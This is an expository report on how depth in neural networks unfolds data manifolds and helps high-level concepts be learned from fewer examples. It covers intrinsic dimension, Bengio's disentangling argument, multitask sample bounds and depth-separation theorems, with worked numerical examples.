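# Why depth gives more abstraction: unfolding data so that high-level concepts can be learned from less data

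## What representations, data manifolds and high-level concepts are

Deep learning trains neural networks that have several layers of computation. A network that recognises photographs takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces a label such as "man" or "dog", and the layers in between turn one list of numbers into the next. Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues argued that these layers gradually unfold the tangled regions of pixel space where real images lie, so that a learner needs fewer examples to learn high-level concepts.

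### Layers and representations

A neural network consists of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. The list of numbers a layer outputs is its *representation* of the network's input, and the next layer takes this list as its own input. A network with three layers therefore computes the composition $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, where $f_i$ is the function computed by layer $i$. *Depth* is the number of successive nonlinear layers between input and output. Training adjusts the weights and biases little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples.

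A very small network is enough to see what a layer can do. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can manage this. Whatever the weights, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the second pair cannot both lie above a threshold while the first pair both lie below it. Now put in a layer of two hidden units (hidden because they are neither input nor output):

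$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

| Inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ | Hidden values $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The hidden layer moves the four points to positions where a weighted sum gives the right answer for all of them. This last step is a *linear readout*, a predictor that takes a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates and has no further layers. The nonlinear function is essential because without it the hidden values would be weighted sums of the inputs, and so would the output. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives this as the reason that stacking purely linear steps cannot produce deeper, more abstract representations.

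### The curse of dimensionality

A 64 by 64 pixel greyscale image is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Learning from labelled examples means guessing the label of a new point from the labels of points already seen. The simplest method copies the label of the nearest of these points, which works well if that point is close.

In many dimensions, randomly scattered points are usually far apart. If P points are scattered at random in a cube with sides of length 1, each has on average 1/P of the volume to itself. A small cube of that volume in d dimensions has sides of length $P^{-1/d}$. *Perspective* (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020) states that the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks at this rate, ignoring constant factors. With a million points, $P^{-1/d}$ is 0.001 in two dimensions but about 0.76 in fifty, which is most of the length of the cube's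 side. Halving the distance takes four times as many points in two dimensions and $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as many in fifty. This exponential growth in the number of points needed is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

The curse of dimensionality affects errors as well as distances. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, defines *sample complexity* as the number of training examples needed to reach a chosen error, such as 1%, on examples outside the training set. In many practical cases the error falls roughly as $P^{-\beta}$, where P is the number of training examples and β depends on the task and the method. If we know only that the function to learn has no infinitely steep slopes, nothing guarantees an exponent better than about 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, according to a review by Geiger, Petrini and Wyart. In fifty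 dimensions, halving the error could then again take $10^{15}$ times the data. The exponents they cite for the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so halving the error takes only four to ten times the data.

So photographs must have some structure that random points in a cube lack. Smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs have similar labels, is not enough structure on its own. Bengio and colleagues point out that the number of times a function of raw pixels rises and falls can grow exponentially with the number of interacting causes behind the image, and a method that relies only on neighbouring examples needs examples for every rise and fall.

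Any figure for sample complexity also depends on whether it includes the examples used to learn the representation. A linear readout on a representation of 100 coordinates has only 101 numbers to fit, and a modest set of examples may be enough. But learning the 100 coordinates may have taken a great many examples, and the total data is the sum of the two.

### The manifold hypothesis

One candidate for the missing structure is that real data fill very little of the space around them. A manifold is a generalisation of a curve or a surface. Any small patch of it looks like flat space of some fixed dimension, however much the whole bends. A crumpled sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional space. The *manifold hypothesis* is the conjecture that images, recorded speech and similar data lie on or near manifolds of far lower dimension than the space that contains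 them. The dimension of the manifold is the data's *intrinsic dimension*.

Some artificial images lie on a low-dimensional manifold by construction. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses dSprites, a set of 64-by-64-pixel images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. Within one shape, only the size, the orientation and the two position coordinates vary, so four numbers determine all 4,096 pixels. Each shape therefore has its own four-dimensional manifold, separate from the other two. The manifold closes on itself in one direction, because rotating a shape far enough brings it back to its starting orientation, while size and position vary between fixed limits.

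These manifolds bend sharply. Averaging a picture of a square on the left with a picture of a square on the right, pixel by pixel, gives a picture with two grey squares, which no setting of the four numbers can produce. The straight line between these two valid images therefore leaves the manifold. *Principal component analysis*, the standard method for reducing dimensions, looks for a flat subspace, and *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) notes that such methods do badly when the data lie near a curved manifold.

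Nobody knows which few numbers would specify a photograph. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two general arguments that the hypothesis is at least roughly right. Changing a photograph's brightness or contrast a little gives another plausible photograph close to the first, and pixels drawn at random practically never make a meaningful picture. The paper then estimates the dimension from the distances between neighbouring images, in effect using the $P^{-1/d}$ argument in reverse. For ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each, the estimates were between 26 and 43.

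They also tested whether learning depends on intrinsic dimension rather than pixel count. Using an image generator with a controllable number of free inputs, they made pictures of two dog breeds and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the networks needed more examples to reach the same error. When they fixed the number of free inputs and enlarged the pictures from 16 pixels a side up to 256, the number of examples needed hardly changed. This is fairly direct evidence that more pixels do not by themselves make learning harder, though it comes from generated pictures. Real image collections with higher intrinsic dimension also generally required more examples, with some exceptions when training examples were few.

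Specific estimates of the number of dimensions are less trustworthy. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that appear to differ in only three respects, two for the camera and one for the lighting. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested popular estimators on manifolds of known dimension and found that they give values that are too low, by a margin that grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Pope and colleagues had checked their estimator on generated images, where it converged to about the right answer, but the published check of that convergence used a dimension of only ten. It is also uncertain whether photographs form a smooth manifold at all. Petrini objects that a finite set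 of images cannot establish this, and *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), whose theorems assume a manifold, calls its low dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise". It seems safe to say that images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but we can't yet say reliably how many.

Petrini takes ImageNet to have about fifty dimensions and about $10^7$ images. Sampling just two points along each dimension would require $2^{50}$ images, about a hundred million times more than are available. Petrini concludes that low dimension cannot fully explain how networks learn from so few images, and that the data must have further structure.

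### What makes a concept abstract

The word "man" applies to very different photographs. A close-up portrait of a man and a photograph of a man far away on a beach share almost no pixel values, but removing the man from the beach photograph changes only a few pixels. The nearest neighbour of a picture of a man, measured pixel by pixel, can therefore easily be a picture with no one in it. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) uses "man" as an example and describes the images that fit the label as a "highly convoluted region in pixel space", which may consist of separate pieces.

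Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found evidence that images lie in separate pieces, at least between categories. One can probably turn any handwritten 2 into any other 2 by small steps that are all recognisable 2s, but going from a 2 to an 8 means passing through shapes that are neither. Brown and colleagues tested for separate pieces using generators, networks that turn random numbers into images. A generator is a continuous function, so if its random inputs come from one connected region, its outputs also form one connected region, which includes the in-between shapes. If real images lie in separate pieces, a separate generator for each class should do better than a single generator given the same amount of computing. On handwritten digits, the separate generators scored 13.5 and the single generator 19.1 on a standard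 measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better. Splitting the digits into random groups instead gave 23.7, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On one collection with 100 classes, the single generator did better, which Brown and colleagues attributed to too few images in each class. They also found that estimated dimensions differ between classes, as one would expect if an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1.

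This report calls a concept *abstract* or *high-level* if it covers many inputs that look unlike one another and people or programs can define it through less abstract concepts. The second condition follows Bengio, for whom a concept is more abstract when its connection to the raw input is more remote and runs through other, less abstract concepts. For example, a man can be defined through a head and limbs, those through simpler shapes, and the shapes through edges. Covering dissimilar inputs is not enough, because "pictures whose top-left pixel is dark" also does that, and you only have to check one pixel to tell whether a picture belongs. An abstract concept need not be a category. Bengio's examples include whether a sentence is in the past tense and how fast an object in a video is moving.

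### Factors of variation, invariance and disentangling

Bengio uses the term *factors of variation* for the properties that can change separately, and often independently, from one example to the next. In dSprites they are shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. For a photograph of a solid object, they include the object's position and orientation and the lighting. Each pixel's value depends on several of these factors at once. Moving the light or turning the object changes almost every pixel, and a shadow can look just like the edge of a second object.

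A representation can be *invariant* to a factor, which means that its numbers stay the same when the factor changes. The small network above gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) identical hidden values, so no later layer can recover which of the two inputs was on, but the task doesn't require that information. Alternatively, a representation can *disentangle* the factors, so that a few coordinates encode the position, a few others encode the shape, and each set barely changes when the other factor does. Disentangling keeps the information about both factors and makes it easier to extract. The pixels also contain the position of the heart, but extracting it from them is harder than in a disentangled representation, where a linear readout of a few coordinates is enough.

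Bengio and colleagues prefer disentangling as a general aim, because the designer of a representation usually does not know which factors later tasks will need. For example, position is irrelevant to a program that names shapes but necessary for a robot arm that picks them up. The case for invariance is stronger when the task is fixed in advance, because dropping irrelevant factors leaves fewer for the readout to separate.

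### Joint and factorised distributions

Labels are one thing to learn from data. Another is which combinations of properties occur together, and how often. A *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values of several variables. Suppose a description of a picture has five variables with ten possible values each. That makes 100,000 combinations, and since their probabilities must add up to one, 99,999 free numbers to estimate. A *factorised distribution* is a joint distribution in which the variables are independent, so that

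$$p(a, b, c, d, e) = p(a)\,p(b)\,p(c)\,p(d)\,p(e).$$

Now there are five tables with nine free numbers each, 45 in all. A learner who knows the distribution factorises needs to see each value of each variable reasonably often, and can then work out the probability of a combination they have never seen.

Whether a distribution factorises depends on which variables describe the data. If a program draws dSprites pictures by picking the shape, size, orientation and position independently, the distribution over those factors is factorised. The distribution over the pixels of the same pictures is not, because a white pixel in the middle of a heart almost certainly has white neighbours. In real photographs, even well-chosen factors depend on one another. For example, sunglasses turn up more often in sunlight. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask that the factors in a good high-level representation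 relate to each other through simple, typically linear, dependencies, which is a weaker requirement than independence.

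## The argument that unfolding the data makes concepts easier to model

If a network could find a representation whose factors have simple dependencies, learning on top of it would be easy. Bengio and his co-authors built the case that deep networks can find one across three works. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) argued that methods without depth need too many examples. Bengio's 2009 monograph developed the idea of reusing simple concepts to build abstract ones, and *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) added the geometric idea of unfolding the data.

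1. A method that generalises only from nearby examples needs about as many examples as there are ups and downs in the function it is learning.
2. As functions of raw pixels, concepts such as "man" have an enormous number of ups and downs.
3. These ups and downs follow a pattern, because they come from a limited number of factors and parts that recur in many combinations.
4. A deep network can use the pattern by computing simple concepts first and building abstract ones from them, which leaves it fewer numbers to fit.
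5. When training succeeds, the deeper layers disentangle the factors, and this unfolds the data manifold.
6. Once the manifold is unfolded, simple models are good enough for both the labels and the joint distribution, and simple models need few examples.

Step 1 has been proved for particular methods. Step 3, that the world consists of recurring parts, is an assumption. Step 5, that training finds these parts, is a conjecture.

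### Why nearby examples are not enough

Bengio and LeCun aimed their argument mainly at kernel machines, then very popular. A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel compares a new input with stored training examples and adds up their weighted contributions. An example's influence fades quickly with its distance from the input. If a straight line through the input space crosses the boundary between two classes 19 times, the machine must store at least ten examples to reproduce that boundary. This holds even if the boundary is a sine wave, which a short formula describes completely. They add that a much simpler boundary might do nearly as well if few examples lie close to the true boundary.

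Images produce many such crossings. When a letter W slides sideways across a picture, a pixel in the lower half goes from white to black and back four times. A U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels. Covering a curved manifold of radius R and dimension d with small flat patches of radius r may take on the order of $(R/r)^d$ patches. Each patch needs at least d + 1 examples, just as it takes three points to fix a plane. With ten dimensions and R five times r, this requires about ten million patches and 107 million examples.

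Reusing parts can avoid this growth. Suppose a picture contains two small shapes, each in any of 100 positions. A method that matches whole pictures needs a template for each of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 arrangements. A network can use 100 detectors for each shape, 200 in all, and combine their outputs in the next layer. A training example with the first shape in the top corner then helps with all 100 arrangements that have that shape in that corner.

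It is less certain that needing fewer detectors also means needing fewer examples. Bengio expects a function with few adjustable elements to generalise better from a given number of examples, as long as the learner has no other source of knowledge. He grants that if the function's ups and downs have no common pattern, no method will do much better than one that relies on nearby examples. The argument therefore depends on the data having such a pattern.

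### Mixing, disentangling and unfolding

The 2012 paper approached unfolding through a practical problem. Many networks of the time generated pictures with a *Markov chain*, a procedure that repeatedly makes a small random change to the current picture. In the long run, the chain produces each picture as often as the model's probabilities require. A chain *mixes* fast if it soon visits all the different kinds of picture. In pixel space it tends to get stuck, because the small changes that lead from one kind to another pass through pictures that are extremely improbable. Bengio and colleagues proposed three hypotheses:

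- H1: If training succeeds, a deeper network can provide representations in which Markov chains mix faster.
- H2: This is partly because deeper representations are better at disentangling the factors of variation.
- H3: Disentangling tends to (a) unfold the manifolds near which the raw data lie, and (b) expand the share of the space that probable points take up.

They illustrate H2 with a factor they call the "reverse video bit", which swaps black and white. A dark object on a light background and its negative are both plausible pictures. But in a 64 by 64 picture, a chain that changes one pixel at a time must change all 4,096 pixels to get from one to the other, and nearly every picture on the way is speckled and implausible. If the representation has a coordinate for this factor, the chain only has to flip that coordinate. The object's shape and position stay the same, and the new picture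 is as plausible as the old one.

H3(a) extends this to every factor. If a representation separates an object's identity, pose and lighting perfectly, one can change the lighting completely and still have a plausible picture. Any move within certain bounds leads to another plausible picture, so the manifold has become flat. H3(b) is about volume. For example, the dSprites dataset has 737,280 pictures of simple shapes, a vanishing fraction of the $2^{4096}$ possible black-and-white pictures of that size. A 20-bit code has 1,048,576 settings, so about 70% of them could stand for real dSprites pictures.

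Unfolding and disentangling are different properties. If two factors fill a square, rotating the square leaves it just as flat, but each coordinate now mixes both factors. Conversely, some factors do not fit on a flat, convex region even when a representation separates them perfectly. For example, orientation wraps around, so it is natural to represent it as a circle. The midpoint between two opposite orientations is then the centre of the circle, which does not correspond to any orientation.

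H1 is also a claim about computing time, since faster mixing means fewer steps to get varied samples. It is relevant to the number of training examples only through unfolding, which might explain the faster mixing. The paper's experiments on handwritten digits and faces were consistent with the hypotheses, but they did not measure how many fewer examples a learner needs.

### Unrolling a spiral

For a spiral, one can calculate the saving. Let a point's distance from the centre equal its angle t, with t running from 0 to 6π. The spiral makes three turns, and its length is

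$$L = \int_0^{6\pi} \sqrt{1+t^2}\,dt \approx 180.$$

Suppose data points are spread evenly along this curve and a learner must estimate their distribution. The points (12.6, 0) and (18.8, 0) are on neighbouring turns. They are 6.3 units apart in a straight line but 99 units apart along the curve, and the midpoint of the straight line lies in the empty gap between the turns.

A learner that treats each example as evidence only about points within a distance of about 1 needs about 180 examples, one for each unit of length. If the examples fall at random, covering every unit takes about 1,040 on average. The learner could use fewer examples if each one counted over a larger distance, but it would then assign a lot of probability to the gaps between the turns. Ozair and Bengio (2014) call this smearing in *Deep Directed Generative Autoencoders*, and point out that in high-dimensional spaces it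 puts far more probability outside the manifold than on it.

Replacing each point with its distance s from the centre, measured along the curve, unrolls the spiral. The data are then uniform between s = 0 and s = 180, so these two endpoints describe the distribution completely. A learner can estimate them by the smallest and largest values in its examples. With n examples, this misses a fraction 2/(n + 1) of the length on average, or 5% with 39 examples. The advantage grows quickly with the number of factors. If three independent factors each move along their own spiral, the local method has to fill $180^3$, or 5.8 million, small cells, while a learner using the unrolled data only has to estimate six endpoints.

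But this calculation assumes that the learner already has the map from points to distances along the curve. A learner that has to trace the spiral by joining up neighbouring examples needs about 180 of them, so it saves no data. To save data, it needs either a further assumption that lets a few examples determine the whole curve, such as a constant gap between turns, or other tasks that can use the same map.

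### What a good encoder must do

Ozair and Bengio turned the idea of unfolding into a formula that a network can be trained on. An *encoder* f maps each input x to a code h = f(x). A *decoder* gives the probability P(x | h) of each input given a code, and a third component, the *prior*, gives the probability P(h) of each code. The inputs and codes are discrete, and the encoder is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same code. Then

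$$\log P(x) \;\ge\; \log P(x \mid h = f(x)) + \log P(h = f(x)).$$

To prove the bound, write the model's probability for x as a sum over all codes, $P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)P(h)$. No term is negative, so the term for h = f(x) is no larger than the whole sum, and taking logarithms gives the bound. The bound is exact when all the other terms are zero, which happens if the decoder gives x no probability under any code except f(x). A decoder with this property always exists in principle, because x determines its own code. The probability of x then equals the joint probability of x and f(x), which is P(f(x)) times P(x | f(x)) by the definition of conditional probability.

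The first term on the right is close to its maximum of zero only if the code contains enough information to reconstruct the input. The second is high only if the prior can fit the distribution of the codes, and Ozair and Bengio used a prior in which the bits of the code are independent. The encoder therefore has to give the codes a simple distribution while keeping the information needed to reconstruct the input.

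A tiny example shows why both terms matter. Suppose there are only two possible pictures, each with two pixels: both black or both white, with probability 1/2 each. Let the decoder and the prior both treat their bits as independent. With logarithms to base 2, the best possible scores for three encoders are:

| Code | $\log_2 P(x \mid h)$ | $\log_2 P(h)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same code for every picture | −2 | 0 | −2 |
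| A copy of both pixels | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| The first pixel only | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The true log-probability of each picture is −1, and only the last encoder gives this value. The other two lead to models that assign a probability of 1/4 to each real picture and the remaining 1/2 to mixed black-and-white pictures, which never occur.

The constant encoder has a perfect score on the second term, because a code that never changes is completely predictable. But the code contains no information about the picture, so the decoder has to model the original data unaided. Ozair and Bengio found that training easily converges to this solution, so they gave the second term no weight at first, while the network learned to reconstruct its inputs, and then raised the weight slowly.

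For continuous data and a smooth, invertible f, there is an exact formula, known as the change of variables:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_H(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|.$$

Here $p_X$ and $p_H$ are the probability densities of the inputs and the codes, and the determinant is the factor by which f stretches small volumes around x. The formula has no reconstruction term because an invertible map loses no information. The determinant prevents f from scoring well just by squeezing the data together. If f halves every number in one-dimensional data, the density of the codes doubles, but the determinant is 1/2 and cancels the gain.

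An invertible f of this kind has to keep the same number of dimensions. To flatten the spiral, it would use one coordinate for distance along the curve and another for distance away from it. Ozair and Bengio call these the signal and noise directions. Telling plausible points from implausible ones is then easy, because it requires only the noise coordinate.

### Ten concepts and their joint distribution

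Unrolling the spiral left a single variable, but describing a scene requires many. A photograph might be described by ten yes-or-no concepts, such as whether it shows a man, a beach or sunglasses. The number of probabilities to estimate depends on how these concepts relate to one another.

| Assumption about the ten concepts | Probabilities to estimate |
|---|---|
| None | $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ |
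| Each depends directly on at most two earlier ones | 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 |
| They form a tree, each depending directly on one other | 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 |
| All are independent | 10 |

The root concept in the tree has a single probability. Each of the other nine concepts has two, one for when the concept it depends on is present and one for when it is absent.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 examples. If all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, about 38% of them will not appear, and a table of raw counts will give them a probability of zero. In a tree whose concepts are each present half the time, every conditional probability is estimated from about 500 examples and has a typical error of about two percentage points. The learner may also have to find out which tree is right. There are 100 million ways to connect ten labelled concepts into a tree, but the number of examples needed to choose among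 candidates grows roughly with the logarithm of their number, so it stays manageable.

As with the spiral, the calculation assumes that the hard part is done. Something must already be turning each photograph into ten correct answers.

### Why simple dependencies are a better aim than independence

A model that treats concepts as independent needs the fewest numbers, but concepts are usually dependent. Suppose half of all photographs are sunny, and people wear sunglasses in 40% of the sunny ones and 2% of the others. Photographs with sunglasses and no sun then make up 1% of the total. A model that treats the two concepts as independent puts them at 10.5%, and more data will not correct it. The tree needs one more number to represent the dependence. Replacing "wears sunglasses" with some measure of how surprising the sunglasses are given the weather could also restore independence, but that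 measure is a different concept from the one we wanted to learn.

Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, lists "simplicity of factor dependencies" among the general assumptions that might help a network find good factors. As evidence, he points to the laws of physics, many of which are simple relations between a few quantities. He adds that anyone who puts a linear readout on a learned representation already makes this assumption. Dependencies can be simple even when there are many of them. For example, ten continuous variables with a joint Gaussian distribution can all be correlated with one another, but 65 numbers are enough to describe the distribution: ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances.

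Dependencies can also be *sparse*, meaning that each variable depends directly on only a few others. *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) proposes to build this into training by having networks learn small groups of high-level variables that support useful predictions. The proposal draws on conscious thought, which includes only a few of the elements the brain represents at a given moment but can still be a useful prediction. In Bengio's example, a pile of blocks is about to fall. It is very hard to predict where each block will land, and harder still to predict every pixel of the resulting picture, but it may be easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table. Language gives some support to the idea, since a sentence usually relates only a few concepts and can still be true and informative.

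Bengio acknowledged that if a network can choose which variables to predict, it can choose trivially predictable ones and learn nothing useful. He left open how to prevent this, and the paper reports no experiments.

Later work made the assumption more precise. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, list sparse dependencies among the assumptions they would like to add to deep learning. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) states a version for data that change over time. A graph specifies which earlier variables and actions affect each high-level variable, and the assumption is that this graph has few connections. In the paper's example, the objects in a scene interact sparsely and an action affects just one of them. Sparsity is plausible for objects in a room, but less obviously so for something like a person's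 mood, which may depend on many things at once.

### Three different savings

"Learning from less data" can refer to three different quantities:

- the examples needed to learn a new concept, given the representation;
- the examples needed to learn the joint distribution of the concepts, given the representation;
- the total data, including whatever it took to learn the representation.

The argument gives good reason to think that a concept can be learned from less data once the network has the right representation. A linear readout has few numbers to fit, however many pixels the picture has, and the tree above has 19 probabilities where the full table has 1,023. Bengio writes that disentangling the factors would be "almost like pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data. But most of the difficulty is then in finding the representation. In the same paper he suggests that more abstract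 tasks may be harder to learn by training, so the network might not find the representation even with plenty of data.

The type of data matters as well as the amount. Photographs without labels are much cheaper than photographs with labels, and a network can learn a useful representation from them if the factors that explain the pictures also explain the labels. It can then learn from far fewer labels, even with the same total number of photographs. Bengio warns that the factors that account for most of the variation in the pictures may not be the ones that matter for the labels. For example, lighting changes nearly every pixel but doesn't affect whether there is a man in the picture.

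One way to reduce the total is to build correct assumptions into the network. Goyal and Bengio call such assumptions "training data in disguise", and suspect that assumptions about how concepts combine could sometimes be worth exponentially more data. They also expect the advantage to shrink when the data set is very large, because the network can then learn much of the same information from the data. The other way to reduce the total is to use the same representation for many tasks.

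### Spreading the cost over many tasks

In *Learning Internal Representations* (COLT 1995), Baxter analysed a learner that uses one representation for n related tasks. He proved that, up to constant factors, a + b/n examples per task are enough for good generalisation. Here a reflects the number of examples needed to learn one task once the representation is known, and b reflects the number needed to learn the representation. Learning all n tasks together then takes na + b examples, whereas learning them separately takes n(a + b).

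Suppose a is 100 and b is one million, and ignore the constant factors:

| Number of tasks | Examples per task | Total, shared representation | Total, separate representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,010,000 | 100,010,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 10,001,000,000 |

With 100 tasks, sharing cuts the total almost a hundredfold. The gain is this large because the representation takes far more data to learn than the readouts. If a were much larger than b, sharing would make little difference. *Learning Model Bias* (2019), which sets out the same theory for neural networks, applies the idea to people. We can learn to recognise a new face from a single example, which suggests that very little is left to learn about each face once we have a good representation of faces in general.

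Bengio extended the idea to every layer of a deep network. The features that help to detect a man, such as edges and body parts, also help with many other visual tasks, so examples from all those tasks help to train them. The high-level features share lower-level ones, so the same saving in data can occur at each level. This is a reason to prefer several layers of shared features to one, though Bengio argues this informally and does not calculate the gain.

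Baxter also showed that a new task, one not used to learn the representation, needs only about a examples. But the guarantee requires on the order of b earlier tasks. In the example above that would be about a million, far more than the 10,000 in the last row. *Learning Model Bias* describes its own bound on the number of tasks as "very large". These results also give numbers of examples that are sufficient, which may be far more than a learner needs. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) points out that a rigorous proof that learning many tasks together is better would need a matching lower bound.

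For a single task, the formula gives no reduction in total data. If depth does reduce it, the reason must be that the task has a structure that a deep network can learn from less data than a shallow network can.

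## What theorems prove about the functions deep networks can represent

Mathematicians have found many functions that a deep network can compute with far fewer units than a shallow one. Most of their theorems are about the number of units, so they concern step 4 of the argument, that depth leaves fewer numbers to fit. Only a few also bound the number of training examples needed.

### A zigzag that doubles with every layer

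The simplest case has one input x between 0 and 1. The *tent map*

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. It takes two hidden units. Applying it twice gives two tents side by side. While x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) runs through every value from 0 to 1, so the second copy draws a complete tent, and it draws another while x goes from 1/2 to 1. Each further copy doubles the number again. With k copies, 2k units in k layers produce a zigzag with $2^k$ straight pieces.

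In a single hidden layer, each unit bends the function at only one point, so producing the zigzag's $2^k - 1$ corners takes $2^k - 1$ units. For k = 20, that is 1,048,575 units, compared with 40 in the deep network.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that the gap remains if the shallower network has several layers and only has to approximate the function. The theorem covers networks of ReLU units, the usual name for units that use max(0, z). For every positive integer k and every number of inputs d, there is a function f such that:

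- a network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units computes f exactly;
- every network with at most k layers and at most $2^k$ units differs from f by at least 1/64 on average over the cube $[0,1]^d$.

The function f is the tent map composed $k^3 + 4$ times and applied to the first input. The proof counts how often a function crosses the height 1/2. Adding a layer multiplies the number of crossings, while adding units to a layer only adds to it. Because f has at least four times as many crossings as the shallower network can produce, the network must often stay on one side of 1/2 while f crosses it.

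The theorem guarantees that a deep network needs fewer units than a shallower one only when the deep network is extremely deep. With k = 12, it rules out shallower networks of up to 4,096 units, but the deep network has 5,196. The deep network is guaranteed to be smaller from k = 13, where it has 4,402 layers. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier version by Telgarsky, for classification, that uses a smaller deep network. That network has 2k layers of at most two units each and makes no errors, while a shallow network needs exponentially many units to do well.

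With 20 copies, moving the zigzag's input by a millionth can take its output from 0 to 1, and few properties of photographs are likely to change that sharply. Telgarsky also proved that depth does not help with arbitrary functions. If someone labels enough points at random, the deep network will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. The number of points needed grows roughly as $k^9$ for networks of the size above. This result agrees with Bengio's concession about functions whose ups and downs have no common pattern.

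### One more layer in many dimensions

A smoother function can also separate deep from shallow networks if it has many inputs. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, compared networks with one and two hidden layers. They proved that there are positive constants c and C, the same in every dimension, such that for each d > C some function g and some probability distribution over the inputs have these properties:

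- a network with two hidden layers of width $C c_\sigma d^{19/4}$ computes g, where $c_\sigma$ depends only on the type of unit;
- every network with one hidden layer of at most $c\,e^{cd}$ units has a mean squared error of at least c.

The function g takes values between −2 and 2, and its slopes grow only as a power of d. It depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate such a function by squaring each coordinate in the first layer and using the second to apply a function of one variable to the sum of the squares.

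In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output varies only along one direction of the input. The proof decomposes functions into waves. The waves of a network with N units cluster around N directions, and at high frequencies these clusters cover a fraction of roughly $N e^{-d}$ of all directions, where d is the input dimension. A function that depends only on distance from the origin has waves equally in every direction, so N must be exponentially large in d for the network to approximate it.

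This function is closer to Bengio's idea than the zigzag is, because distance works as an intermediate concept. A network that computes the distance first needs few neurons to approximate the function. But the theorem doesn't give values for c and C, so it doesn't show how many inputs the function must have before the gap matters.

### Folding and unfolding

The tent map saves units because it gives different inputs the same value. Both 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.6, and after a second copy 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 all become 0.8. Anything the later layers compute then applies to all four inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this as folding the input space. With two inputs, the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (|x_1|, |x_2|)$ takes four units, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). It folds the plane along both axes so that the four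 quadrants coincide. If a later layer draws the single straight line $|x_1| + |x_2| = 1$, it produces a four-sided diamond in the original plane.

They measured a network's flexibility by its number of *linear regions*, the pieces of input space on which it computes a single linear function. With two inputs, 20 units in one hidden layer produce at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. If the 20 units form two layers of ten, the first layer can fold each axis into five segments, which maps 25 squares of the input space onto one. The second layer can cut that one square into 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, and the cuts repeat in all 25 squares, so the network can have at least 25 × 56 = 1,400 regions. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, had already shown that depth gives an exponential advantage in the limit of very many layers.

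Folding is the opposite of unfolding the data manifold in one respect. Folding maps different inputs to the same output, which gives invariance, while unfolding must keep different points of the manifold apart so that a decoder can reconstruct them.

A decoder can nevertheless use folding to reconstruct a manifold. For example, the graph of the zigzag is a curve in the plane, with x as its first coordinate and the composed tent map as its second. An encoder can flatten this curve by dropping the second coordinate, but the decoder has to compute the zigzag to recover the curve from x. A deep decoder can compute it with a number of units proportional to k, while one with a single hidden layer needs at least $2^k - 1$.

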